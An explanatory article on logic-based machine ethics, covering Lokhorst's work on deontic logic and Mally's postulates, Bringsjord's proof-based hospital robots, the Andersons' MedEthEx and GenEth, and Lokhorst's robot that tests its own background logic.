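# Gert-Jan Lokhorst and logic-based machine ethics: his meta-ethical robot, its rivals and its critics

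## Machine ethics, deontic logic and Lokhorst's earlier work

Machine ethics is the study of whether and how people can build machines that make acceptable moral decisions. It differs from the general ethics of technology, which concerns what engineers and users ought to do with machines. In one approach, logic-based machine ethics, people write an ethical code (the machine's moral rules or principles) in formal logic and let a program draw conclusions from it. In 2011 the Dutch philosopher Gert-Jan Lokhorst proposed that such a robot should also test the logic in which it reasons about right and wrong. His proposal is based on his earlier work in the logic of obligation.

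Success in machine ethics depends on the kind of moral agent one hopes to build. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), James Moor distinguished four. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, even a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations built into its design, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount and limits daily withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to the situation and finds a reasonable solution when they conflict. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, makes moral judgments too, but also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something).

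Moor recommended aiming for explicit agents because he thought implicit agents were too modest a goal and full agents might never exist. He left the method open, mentioning neural networks and genetic algorithms as alternatives to programmed rules. Logic-based machine ethics is the most literal way to pursue his goal, since the machine stores its principles as formulas and deduces its verdicts from them.

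### Deontic logic and its tools

Ordinary logic has symbols for "not" (¬), "and" (&), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), but none for obligation. Deontic logic adds the operator O, so OA means "it is obligatory that A". O can also express prohibition and permission, since A is forbidden when O¬A holds and permitted when O¬A does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* treats Georg Henrik von Wright, who published on the subject in 1951, as the central figure in the development of deontic logic into a full branch of symbolic logic.

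The usual textbook system, standard deontic logic, consists of ordinary logic plus one rule and two axioms:

- If A is provable, then so is OA.
- O(A → B) → (OA → OB). Suppose it is obligatory that a nurse records a dose if she gives it, and also obligatory that she gives it. Then it is obligatory that she records it.
- OA → ¬O¬A. No two obligations contradict each other.

The system has well-known oddities. Its first rule makes it obligatory that it either rains or does not rain. It also has paradoxes, including Roderick Chisholm's, about duties that arise only because someone has broken another duty.

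Two kinds of program do the reasoning. A theorem prover searches for a proof of a formula, a chain of permitted steps from the axioms to the formula. A countermodel finder searches for a situation in which the axioms hold and the formula fails. One formula that fails in standard deontic logic is A → OA, "if A is the case, then A is obligatory". In that logic, OA is true when A holds in every ideal situation, where everyone does what they ought. Suppose A means "the thief steals". A countermodel can then consist of an actual situation in which he steals and an ideal one in which he does not. This makes A true and OA false, so A → OA does not follow from the axioms.

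The prover and the model finder complement each other, because a prover that has found nothing may not have searched long enough. No program can settle every case in the richer logics. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) use both kinds of program in LogiKEy, their framework for reasoning about norms, and reported that in practice this limit often does not hinder efficient experiments.

### DX and DEAL

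Lokhorst took degrees in medicine (1980) and philosophy (1985) at Erasmus University Rotterdam, followed by a doctorate in philosophy in 1992, according to his *Curriculum Vitæ* (2018). He taught there until 2004 and then moved to Delft University of Technology, where he became a senior researcher in 2008.

Lokhorst's work on obligations in computer programs began with DX, an expert system (a program that applies stored if-then rules) that Ronald M. Lee had written to answer questions about what people must, may and may not do. One of its rules, `permit(X: permit(Y: use-copier)) if chair(X)`, means that whoever is chair may permit others to use the copier. In *Reasoning About Actions and Obligations in First-Order Logic*, Lokhorst (1996) set out to discover what logic such rules belong to.

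His answer was to treat actions as things with names. "Job is poor" is a sentence, but "God's making Job poor" is a name, so "is permitted" can apply to it just as "is poor" applies to Job. This keeps statements about duty within first-order logic, the ordinary logic of objects and their properties, and the simple if-then statements run directly in the programming language Prolog. Von Wright had given up a similar idea because he could not see how to place one permission inside another. The copier rule contains such a nesting, and Lokhorst showed how to interpret it.

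He also found DX inadequate because it could express neither complex actions, such as doing one thing or another, nor a duty to do one thing upon doing another. Lokhorst added "not", "and" and "or" for actions, and then further axioms, until the system had the same theorems as standard deontic logic wherever their languages overlap. Each addition made the logic harder to program, and he conceded that the practical advantages he had started with were "quickly lost".

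DEAL (deontic epistemic action logic) was more ambitious. In *Deontic Logic and Computer-Supported Computer Ethics*, Van den Hoven and Lokhorst (2002) analysed what moral arguments about information technology have in common, expressed it in a single logic, and indicated how information systems could implement that logic. They had large organisations in mind, where hundreds of people handle sensitive data under different duties. Working out by hand what all the rules together permit is difficult, even though deciding what one clerk may tell another can be trivial.

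DEAL joins the operator O to two others. KₐB means that agent a knows that B, and [a STIT: B] means that a "sees to it that" B. Together they can express duties about information. A physician's duty to tell a patient any fact A about the patient's health, for instance, becomes:

Physician(y, x) → O[y STIT: KₓA(x)]

In words: if y is x's physician, then it is obligatory that y sees to it that x knows A.

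That formula comes from Vincent Wiegel's *SophoLab*, a 2007 Delft doctoral thesis that Lokhorst helped supervise and Moor helped examine. Wiegel wanted explicit ethical agents in Moor's sense, and he tested DEAL on an application for life insurance. Lokhorst had co-written an earlier version of this work, *Privacy, Deontic Epistemic Action Logic and Software Agents* (2005). The test case had six sets of data and five roles, among them the client, the client's physician and the insurer's physician. Problems could arise if the insurer asked the client's physician about matters outside the client's written consent, or if the client posted the medical form in the wrong envelope and a clerk opened it instead of the medical underwriter.

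Wiegel reported that he could turn every relevant moral notion into working code. The plans were simple, usually with conditions of one to four variables, but the web of plans and messages soon grew so large that he struggled to keep track of it, even with software to help. In the basic version, an agent could not ignore an obligation. Wiegel thought this morally uninteresting and added a second layer of reasoning to choose between conflicting plans.

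Wiegel used DEAL as a specification and translated it into code by hand, so the agents themselves did not reason in it. No compiler for such logics existed, and he cited results by Joseph Halpern suggesting that automatic reasoning in them might be too slow to be practical. In one of the propositions he defended with his thesis, he called combinations of such logics excellent for modelling required moral behaviour but "of little use in implementing" it. His agents are hard to classify by Moor's standard, because they weigh one plan against another, but the moral principles behind the plans were formulas only in the designer's specification. Lokhorst's later robot, a design with nine modules, was to contain both the formulas and the provers.

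### Mally's postulates

Lokhorst drew on the first formal system of deontic logic, published by the Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally in 1926, for that robot's principles of obligation. Mally hoped to found an exact science of ethics on it. His system concerns what ought to be the case, whereas DX attaches obligations only to what someone does. He started from five postulates, given here with the modern O in place of his exclamation mark. "A requires B" means A → OB, ↔ means "if and only if", and U stands for "the unconditionally obligatory".

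| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| I | If A requires B, and if B then C, then A requires C | ((A → OB) & (B → C)) → (A → OC) |
| II | If A requires B and A requires C, then A requires B and C | ((A → OB) & (A → OC)) → (A → O(B & C)) |
| III | A requires B exactly when "if A then B" is itself obligatory | (A → OB) ↔ O(A → B) |
| IV | The unconditionally obligatory is obligatory | OU |
| V | The unconditionally obligatory does not require its own negation | ¬(U → O¬U) |

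In words they sound harmless. Mally added them to classical propositional logic, the background logic of his day, in which "if B then A" is true whenever A is true, whatever B may be about. "If the moon is full, Vienna is in Austria" counts as true simply because Vienna is in Austria. This ordinary "if" is enough to wreck the system:

1. Suppose A is the case. Then "if U then A" is true, because A is.
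2. "If OU then OU" is true, as any statement of that form is.
3. Postulate I, with OU in its first place, U in its second and A in its third, reads: ((OU → OU) & (U → A)) → (OU → OA).
4. Lines 1 and 2 supply both conditions, so OU → OA.
5. Postulate IV gives OU. Therefore OA.

So if A is the case, A is obligatory. The converse, that A is the case if it is obligatory (OA → A), follows from postulates I and V. Suppose A were obligatory but not the case. Under the ordinary "if", U → OA would be true because OA is true, and A → ¬U would be true because A is false. Postulate I would then yield U → O¬U, which contradicts postulate V.

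Together the two results make A and OA equivalent. Mally had derived thirty-five theorems and called thirteen of them strange, but this equivalence was not among them. Karl Menger published it in 1939 and concluded that it ruins the theory. The sign for obligation becomes superfluous, since one can insert or delete it anywhere without changing what is true. A machine with this logic could never find that something had gone wrong, because if a patient is bleeding, it follows that the patient ought to be bleeding. Almost all later deontic logicians have accepted Menger's judgment.

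Sixty years later Lokhorst (1999), in *Ernst Mally's Deontik (1926)*, argued that the problem was less Mally's principles than the logic he had added them to. Lokhorst moved the postulates into the relevance logic R, in which "if A then B" holds only where A is really connected to B. R lacks the principle A → (B → A), so the truth of A no longer guarantees "if U then A", and the proof fails at its first line.

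Lokhorst ruled out other proofs of A → OA, besides the blocked one, by comparing his relevance version of Mally with a system of the logician Alan Ross Anderson. Anderson also built on R, but defined OA as u → A, where u is "the good thing". In his system A → OA is therefore shorthand for A → (u → A), an instance of the pattern that R excludes, and it is not a theorem. Every theorem of Lokhorst's version is also a theorem of Anderson's system, so A → OA is not a theorem of Lokhorst's version either. The same comparison shows that OA → A is not a theorem of Lokhorst's version.

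The new system also matched Mally's sense of what was plausible better than the original did. Lokhorst counted how many of the thirty-five theorems came out as Mally would have wished, with the plausible ones provable and the strange ones not. There were 22 in the original system and 25 in the relevance version. He offered this as a diagnosis and declined to defend any of the systems in the paper, because relevance versions of deontic logic have problems of their own.

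The current account is the January 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mally's Deontic Logic*, which Lokhorst co-wrote. The relevance version scores 23 there, partly because the entry translates some formulas differently. The entry also shows that not every change of background logic works. Both halves of Menger's result still follow under strict implication, an "if" that requires a necessary link but not a relevant one. Intuitionistic logic, which drops the principle that every statement is either true or false, blocks OA → A but not A → OA.

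The revised entry puts more of the blame on the postulates than was the case in 1999. Menger's result follows from postulates I, IV and V, and also from I, III and V. IV and V are formally sound on their own, so I and III are the suspects. Postulate I has unacceptable consequences. Suppose that if John has stolen, he ought to go to jail, and that he is so ill that he will in fact die if he goes there. By I, if John has stolen, he ought to die. Postulate III also has unacceptable consequences. If John has stolen nothing, then under the ordinary "if" it is true that if he has stolen, he ought to get a medal. By III, it is then obligatory that if he has stolen, he gets a medal.

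One can therefore keep classical logic and change the postulates instead. In 2013 Stefania Centrone dropped III and restricted I to cases where "if B then C" is provable, not just true. The argument against John then fails, because his death in jail is a fact about his health and can't be proved by logic alone. The resulting system is equivalent to standard deontic logic and has the same oddities. A similar repair, which keeps III but changes the definition of "requires", matches Mally's expectations on 18 of the 35 theorems, compared with 23 for the relevance version. This favours relevance logic if the aim is to be faithful to Mally, but less strongly if the aim is a sound ethical code, because Mally's sense of what was plausible was unreliable. For example, he accepted "A requires A", which under his own definition is A → OA.

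## Two other designs: Bringsjord's hospital robots and the Andersons' medical adviser

By the time Lokhorst described his robot in 2011, two other groups had written programs that reasoned from explicit moral principles about hospital patients. Both had papers at a symposium on machine ethics organised by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI 2005). Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, who contributed *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic*, wanted robots to obey a code that people had chosen. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson wanted a program to learn its principle from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases.

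### Acting only on proof

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, proposed that a robot should perform an action only if it can be proved permissible in a deontic logic that people have selected. The robot should also perform every relevant obligatory action, as far as ties and conflicts allow. Requiring proof of permissibility is stricter than banning only what the robot can prove to be forbidden, because the robot does not act when its theorem prover finds no proof either way.

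Bringsjord and his co-authors gave three reasons for relying on logic. Ethicists already work this way, stating theories and dilemmas in sentences and arguing from them. Logic also has a long record of success in computer science. The third reason is trust, which matters most for a machine with power over patients. Passing many tests does not guarantee that a program will handle the next case correctly, so Bringsjord's group wanted a proof that it would behave as expected. But such a proof depends on its formulas being correct. If a robot has the wrong facts about a patient, a valid proof can still lead it to do harm.

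To build such a robot, people first write an ethical code in English. Engineers translate it into formulas and add general truths about time, events and actions, along with local facts such as the hospital's floor plan. Bringsjord and colleagues expressed no preference among ethical theories and would let overseers mix them, for example by using a utilitarian rule for painkiller doses and a duty-based rule for mercy killing. They insisted on proofs in a style people can follow, because many theorem provers produce proofs only specialists can read.

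Standard deontic logic has no place for agents and their actions, so they used a logic by John Horty, for which Yuko Murakami had supplied axioms. In it, ⊖R₁P means that robot R₁ ought to see to it that P, and ΔR₁P means that R₁ does see to it that P.

### The intensive-care example

Their example is set in 2020, in a hospital intensive-care unit where two robots work overnight. R1 looks after H1, a patient on life support who should gradually recover. R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but has extreme pain that only a very costly drug controls. Each robot could do something terrible to its patient. R1 could end H1's life support without authorisation (the action *term*) so that her organs can go to five people who will otherwise soon die. R2 could withhold H2's drug to save the hospital money (*delay*).

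The two robots' choices give four outcomes, which Bringsjord and his co-authors ranked with plus and minus signs. They avoided numbers so as not to suggest a utilitarian calculation.

| | R2 gives the drug on time | R2 delays the drug |
|---|---|---|
| R1 keeps life support on | +!! (best) | − (bad) |
| R1 ends life support | −! (very bad) | −!! (worst) |

The four candidate codes are named J, J*, O and O*. (The last two names have nothing to do with the operator O.) J is a harsh utilitarian code for R1, and J* extends it to R2. O is closer to common sense but covers only R2, and O* extends it to R1. For each code, a person uses the prover to check whether the best outcome follows.

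| Code | R1 ought to | R2 ought to | Does +!! follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | perform *term* | (no rule) | No |
| J* | perform *term* | perform *delay* | No |
| O | (no rule) | avoid *delay* | No |
| O* | avoid *term* | avoid *delay* | Yes |

The proof for O* is short:

1. Suppose O* is in force. O* includes O, so O is in force too.
2. By O, R2 ought to see to it that there is no delay: ⊖R₂¬delay.
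3. By O*, R1 ought to see to it that life support stays on: ⊖R₁¬term.
4. Both robots do what they ought, so ΔR₁¬term and ΔR₂¬delay.
5. By the ranking, this is the outcome +!!.

Step 4 assumes that robots meet their "stringent" obligations, which are those they are also obliged to see to it that they have. In symbols, the assumption for R₁ is ⊖R₁⊖R₁P → ΔR₁P, and the one for R₂ has the same form. The short proof works only if the obligations in steps 2 and 3 are stringent, and Bringsjord and his co-authors left people working with an interactive prover to determine whether they are.

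Of the other codes, J and J* rule out the best outcome, because R1 kills its patient under both. O allows the best outcome but does not guarantee it, because nothing in O stops R1 from killing its patient. The method is useful for finding gaps like this, which would be easy to miss in a code with thousands of rules. The example is a weak test of anything more, because people supplied the ranking and O* consists of exactly the two obligations that produce the best outcome.

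People choose the code by supposing each candidate in turn and querying the provers and countermodel finders about its consequences. Lokhorst's robot, by contrast, was meant to run some tests of this kind itself, on the logics in which it reasons. When the reasoning of Bringsjord's robots gives no verdict, they suspend their behaviour and consult a team of human overseers, who work out whether the action is permissible, forbidden or obligatory. Stopping can be harmful, though. If R2 stops because it has no verdict about the painkiller, H2 goes without it until somebody intervenes.

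### Speed, scope and later work

Bringsjord and his co-authors conceded three problems. One is that people break their obligations, and the two basic conditions contain no guidance for a robot in a situation that is already immoral. Chisholm's paradox is an example of this problem.

Another problem is speed. Reasoning is slower in more expressive logics, and the hospital example needs a less expressive logic than a realistic code would. Even Asimov's First Law, that a robot may not harm a human being, requires formulas that generalise over states of affairs. Bringsjord and his co-authors estimated that the code, the general truths and the local facts would together come to no more than four million formulas, and they argued that programs could already reason fast enough over sets that large. But the robots would probably also need mixtures of several logics translated into first-order logic,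 and Bringsjord and his co-authors accepted that finding proofs in these would take time.

The third limit is that the method cannot be applied to an activity if people cannot formulate a code for it. They therefore recommended that nobody build robots for life-or-death situations in which ethicists and computer scientists cannot state the governing principles in clear English.

Later designs from Bringsjord's group save time by using the slow logic only when necessary. Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, presented a system with four layers. The first is a fast, shallow check that picks out situations that need moral reasoning. The second looks for a similar case that the system has already decided. If it finds none, the third uses a prover in a much richer logic, with formulas for what agents know, believe, intend and ought to do at particular times.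 The fourth adds a stronger "if", for statements about what would have happened had the robot acted otherwise. The same lecture covered robots that act on a desire against their own belief about what they ought to do, a fault the group wanted to prevent by design.

The group's RAIR Lab has also written a program that converts some English sentences into formulas, and filmed a robot facing a dilemma over a medical kit. The robot looks for a creative solution, such as dividing the kit in half, and makes a forced choice if it finds none. Under the 2006 method, it would have stopped and called for help.

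The 2006 example also assumed that the robots' information was consistent. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola dropped that assumption in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (2021). In their scenario, one machine reports that a claim is true, a second reports that it is false, and a third recommends believing something else with a certain likelihood. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a robot that accepted the first two reports could prove any action permissible, including *term*. Their "adjudicator" weighs the arguments behind the reports and recommends a course of action to people, with a justification. It must be able to withdraw conclusions as new reports arrive, tolerate some contradictions and assign strengths to claims, and a machine must be able to check every step of its arguments.

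The same article describes how to install the ethics. Engineers choose one or more ethical theories, automate the proofs, build the reasoning into the robot's operating system and install that system in a physical robot. Placing the ethical checks above the operating system would be quicker, but it would guard only against obviously dangerous abilities and leave the checks open to tampering. In 2023 two members of the group, Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, joined other researchers in claiming that machines can already be artificial moral agents (Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, 2023).

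### MedEthEx: learning a principle from verdicts

The Andersons also began with a ready-made theory. Their program Jeremy, named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, asked a user how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring to each person, and how likely this was. It multiplied each amount by its likelihood, added up the results and recommended the action with the highest total. This method can favour killing one person to save five, as in R1's *term*. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) rejected the theory for that reason in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*.

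The Andersons turned to W. D. Ross, who held that people have several prima facie duties, each of which a weightier duty can override. Ross offered little beyond intuition for deciding which duty is weightier in a given case. With MedEthEx, their medical adviser, the Andersons tried to supply a method for one dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommends. The health worker must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal.

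The three duties that bear on the choice are preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. Ethicists score each action on each duty from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (the greatest satisfaction), with 0 for a duty that is not involved. On autonomy, trying again scores −1, while accepting the refusal scores +2 if the health worker believes it is fully autonomous and +1 if not. A fully autonomous decision is based on adequate understanding and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner obstacles such as pain or irrational fear.

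The dilemma has 18 possible cases. MedEthEx learned from four of them, shown here with scores for harm, good and autonomy in that order.

| | What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| 2 | A drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
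| 3 | Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| 4 | Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, because he is depressed and resigned to being an outcast | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

The verdicts came from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist. For each case, the program subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's scores, which gives (−4, −4, +3) for the first patient. It also makes a negative example by swapping the two actions.

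Cases 1 and 3 show that fixed weights for the duties would not have worked. Let *a* be the weight of autonomy and *h* the sum of the weights of harm and good. The verdict in case 3 requires 2*h* > 2*a*, and the verdict in case 1 requires 3*a* > 4*h*. Together these imply 3*a* > 4*a*, which is impossible if autonomy has a positive weight.

The Andersons therefore used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules. The program searches for a set of conditions such that every positive example meets at least one of them and no negative example meets any. It found four. One action is preferable to the other if its lead over the other satisfies any of these:

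- autonomy at least +3
- harm at least −1, good at least −3 and autonomy at least −1
- harm at least +1 and autonomy at least −2
- good at least +3 and autonomy at least −2

For the man who refuses the antibiotic, accepting his decision leads by +3 on autonomy. This satisfies the first condition, so his refusal stands although he will probably die. If he refuses because of a false rumour, accepting scores only +1 on autonomy, so its lead falls to +2 and it satisfies none of the conditions. Trying again leads by (+4, +4, −2), which satisfies the third condition, so the advice changes.

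In words, a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any preventable harm or a severe loss of benefit. Anderson and colleagues reported that these conditions gave the correct answers in the other 14 cases. It is impressive that so few conditions were enough, but all the cases involve a single dilemma with two possible actions, and the project's ethicist had helped decide which answers were correct.

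### EthEl and GenEth

MedEthEx only advised, partly because the Andersons expected people to accept an adviser more readily than a machine that acts. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson 2010) describes how they then programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, to bring patients their medicine and remind them to take it. An overseer, typically a physician, enters the time of the dose, the greatest possible harm and benefit, and how long each would take to arise or disappear. As time passes, the robot recalculates the scores for its three duties. It repeats the reminder once its principle favours doing so, and e-mails the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. The Andersons planned a full version for elder care, EthEl, that would also run errands, fetch a nurse for someone in distress and recharge itself when nothing more important was pending.

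The Andersons changed the principle when they applied it to a robot. In their 2010 version, the robot should challenge the patient whenever it would otherwise fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect the patient's welfare, even if the patient's refusal is fully autonomous. MedEthEx would have accepted the decision of the man with religious objections, but under this version he could expect reminders and a report to his doctor. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018), Anderson, Anderson and Berenz tried the general method in both a simulated and a real robot.

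Anderson and Anderson (2014) made the method general in *GenEth* by no longer giving the program a fixed list of duties. An ethicist enters cases, with the relevant features and a verdict for each, and the program builds up the duties and their scales from these. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist must either name a further relevant feature or widen a scale. In their example of a car that can take control from its driver, the first two cases involved collisions, staying in lane and the driver's autonomy. The next case, a driver speeding to hospital with a passenger, required two more duties, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people.

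They compared GenEth's answers to 28 questions with those of five ethicists. The questions covered medication reminders, treatment refusals, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program 123 times out of 140, or 88%, and a majority sided with it on every question. This result looks better than it should because about 60% of the questions were cases from which the program had learned, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that ethicist the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85%. The most contested area was treatment refusal, the dilemma for which the Andersons had built MedEthEx. They replied that people were unlikely to leave such a sensitive decision to a machine anyway.

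### Can intuitions carry the weight?

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), Hooker and Kim objected that the method rests on moral intuitions, which conflict and shift with morally irrelevant details of a situation. They doubted that ethicists' intuitions are better than other people's. Their evidence for this is indirect because, as they acknowledged, the survey they cited compared ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour. They also argued that the method doesn't help where ethicists disagree.

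The Andersons had already answered the point about disagreement in 2014. They argued that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree, and that GenEth can at least show whether the dispute is about the relevant features, their degree or their relative importance. They also expected people to agree more easily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. In *GenEth* (2018), they restated their confidence that a consensus would emerge in many of the areas where such machines are likely to work. Hooker and Kim replied to the first of these arguments that a machine may have to choose, since doing nothing is also a choice. Their reply is convincing for a robot already at the bedside, but less so for an adviser that can return the question to the person who asked it.

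Hooker and Kim also attacked the scoring of autonomy. In their example, a company has an innocent manager jailed to raise its share price, which benefits ten thousand shareholders. They argued that to condemn this, the Andersons would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, although −2 would be enough if there were one shareholder. This would be true only if the program added up scores, which it does not. Under the first condition that MedEthEx learned, an action that scores far enough above the alternative on autonomy is preferred, whatever the other scores are.

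Hooker and Kim's objection about medication reminders is more damaging. The Andersons counted telling an overseer that a patient had skipped a dose as a violation of the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim replied that a report does not in itself stop the patient from doing anything, so it violates no one's autonomy. Even if reports led to a loss of privileges, they argued, reporting would be acceptable if the patient had given informed consent beforehand. The disagreement is over a score that an ethicist assigns before any learning begins. Assigning that score is already part of the moral judgment, and inductive logic programming cannot correct it. Hooker and Kim wanted to derive rules from the consistency of an agent's reasons instead, but conceded that a human programmer would still have to apply them.

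### A chosen code or a learned principle

Bringsjord's overseers approve a whole code before any patient arrives, and can then trace each of the robot's actions to a rule they accepted. But they get little help in writing the code. The Andersons complained in 2014 that work in deontic logic did not supply the principles machines need. The Andersons' own ethicists judge one case at a time, which is often easier than stating a general rule, and the program may then produce a rule none of them had formulated.

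The second condition that MedEthEx learned also covers combinations of scores that no ethicist had considered, because no negative example had ruled them out. Bringsjord's complaint about testing applies here, since agreement on past cases does not guarantee a good verdict on the next. People could still combine the two methods, because MedEthEx learns logical formulas and applies them with a theorem prover. Overseers could adopt the learned principle as their code and demand a proof before every action. They would then have a proof that the robot was following the principle, but their grounds for the principle would still be four verdicts.

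## Lokhorst's robot that tests its own logic

Bringsjord's group and the Andersons chose the logic their machines reasoned with and did not design the machines to evaluate it. In *Computational Meta-Ethics*, Lokhorst (2011) proposed a robot that would evaluate its own logic. He started from Moor's idea of an explicit ethical agent. Such an agent's moral standards can be inconsistent, incomplete or inappropriate in light of other standards, and whether these faults appear depends partly on the rules of reasoning. For example, Mally's postulates make every fact obligatory in classical logic but not in the relevance logic R.

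Lokhorst therefore wanted robots to have some meta-ethical ability, meaning that they could reason about their own moral reasoning. Part of the attraction was intellectual, since philosophers like to say "anything you can do, I can do meta". He also saw a practical benefit, because a robot's standards may need examining during design or after it is put to work, and he thought programs could do some of this more easily and reliably than people. He took his tools from computational metaphysics, in which philosophers use theorem provers to study metaphysical theories, and saw little reason to think meta-ethics would be harder.

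### Nine modules and four criteria

The robot has nine modules. Seven contain background logics, which the robot can switch on and off. The eighth contains Mally's postulates, and the ninth, called Meta, is a monitor that tests each background logic together with the postulates. The postulates and the monitor are fixed. The arrow in the postulates takes its meaning from whichever background logic is on, so "A requires B" (A → OB) means something slightly different under each logic.

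The seven background logics are:

- a weak logic of strict implication, the "if" that requires a necessary link
- Łukasiewicz's logic, which has infinitely many degrees of truth between false and true
- intuitionistic logic
- R, the relevance logic of Lokhorst's 1999 paper
- RM, which is R plus A → (A → A)
- RM3, which is R plus (¬A & B) → (A → B) and A ∨ (A → B)
- KR, which is R plus (A & ¬A) → B, so that anything follows from a contradiction

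Lokhorst chose weak versions of strict implication and of Łukasiewicz's logic because anything provable in a weak logic is also provable in the stronger ones that contain it. If the weak logic of strict implication yields an unacceptable formula, so do the better-known systems S1 to S5. Likewise, any unacceptable formula provable in Łukasiewicz's infinite-valued logic is also provable in all his logics with a finite number of truth values, including the two-valued one, which is classical logic.

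The monitor judges each combination by four formulas, the meta-ethical criteria.

| | Formula | In words | The monitor wants it to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | A → OA | If A is the case, A is obligatory | unprovable |
| T2 | OA → A | If A is obligatory, A is the case | unprovable |
| T3 | O(A ∨ B) → (OA ∨ OB) | If "A or B" is obligatory, then A is obligatory or B is | unprovable |
| D | OA → ¬O¬A | If A is obligatory, its negation is not | provable |

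T1 and T2 are the two halves of Menger's result. Lokhorst and Lou Goble (2004), in *Mally's Deontic Logic*, reported that deontic logicians generally think an adequate system must at least lack both. T3 is less dramatic but also wrong, because a nurse may be obliged to give a drug as a tablet or as an injection without being obliged to give either one in particular. Mally objected to T3, and he endorsed the idea behind D when he wrote that correct willing is free of contradictions.

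### How the monitor reaches a verdict

The monitor uses the theorem prover Prover9 and the countermodel finders Mace4 and MaGIC, all free software. It runs the prover and a countermodel finder on the same formula at the same time until one finishes. As long as the logic is consistent and the programs work correctly, only one of them can succeed, because a formula cannot have both a proof and a countermodel.

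The monitor accepts a background logic once the finders have refuted T1, T2 and T3 and the prover has derived D. It rejects the logic if the prover derives any of T1, T2 or T3, or if the finders produce a countermodel to D. It remains undecided until one of these conditions is met.

In a relevance logic, a countermodel can take the form of a truth table with more than two values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Mally's Deontic Logic* contain one that MaGIC found for R. It has six values, 0 to 5, of which 1, 3 and 5 count as acceptable. Every theorem of R plus Mally's postulates always has an acceptable value, so a formula that ever takes the value 0, 2 or 4 is not a theorem. With U set at 2, the table gives these values for negation and obligation:

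| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| OA | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

In this table, an "if … then" statement whose first part has the value 1 has the same value as its second part. That makes three of the refutations short:

1. Let A be 1. Then OA is 0, so A → OA is 0, and T1 fails.
2. Let A be 2. Then OA is 1, so OA → A is 2, and T2 fails.
3. Let A be 2 again. Then ¬A is 3, O¬A is 1 and ¬O¬A is 4. Since OA is 1, OA → ¬O¬A is 4, and D fails.

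T3 fails when A is 1 and B is 4. R therefore avoids all three undesirable formulas but lacks the desirable one, and the monitor rejects it.

Prover9 quickly derived all four formulas under strict implication. Under Łukasiewicz's logic, it took several hours to derive T1 and T2, and the proofs were about a hundred lines long. Lokhorst printed them to show that nobody should attempt such work without a computer. Refuting T3 in intuitionistic logic took some human ingenuity as well as MaGIC.

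### Why only KR passes

In Lokhorst's results, + means the formula is provable from Mally's postulates in that background logic, and − means it has a countermodel.

| Background logic | T1 | T2 | T3 | D | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict implication | + | + | + | + | Reject |
| Łukasiewicz | + | + | + | + | Reject |
| Intuitionistic | + | − | − | + | Reject |
| R | − | − | − | − | Reject |
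| RM | − | − | + | − | Reject |
| RM3 | − | + | + | + | Reject |
| KR | − | − | − | + | Accept |

The paper misprints one axiom of intuitionistic logic as A → (¬A → A) instead of A → (¬A → B), but that row is the same with either version.

Intuitionistic logic fails on T1 because it keeps the principle A → (B → A), on which the classical proof of T1 depends. RM fails on T3 because it contains the theorem (A → B) ∨ (B → A), so one of any two statements implies the other. "A or B" is then equivalent to the weaker of the two, and an obligation to bring about "A or B" is an obligation to bring about that one.

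KR adds only one principle to R, that anything follows from a contradiction, and this principle makes D provable. Suppose A and ¬A were both obligatory. By Mally's second postulate, the contradiction A & ¬A would be obligatory too. Because a contradiction implies everything in KR, the first postulate would then make everything obligatory, including "if U then ¬U". By the third postulate, U would require its own negation, which the fifth postulate denies. In R the argument stops at the obligatory contradiction, because a contradiction doesn't imply everything there.

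The verdict depends mainly on two of the criteria. If the monitor did not require D, it would accept R as well as KR, and if it did not rule out T1, it would accept intuitionistic logic. Dropping only T2 or only T3 would not change the verdict. T1 is hard to defend, but D is open to dispute. Someone who has promised to be in two places at once may well have two obligations that cannot both be met, and a logic with D cannot express this unless O is reserved for what a person ought to do after weighing everything up. Lokhorst's robot has no step for this weighing, whereas MedEthEx weighed its prima facie duties.

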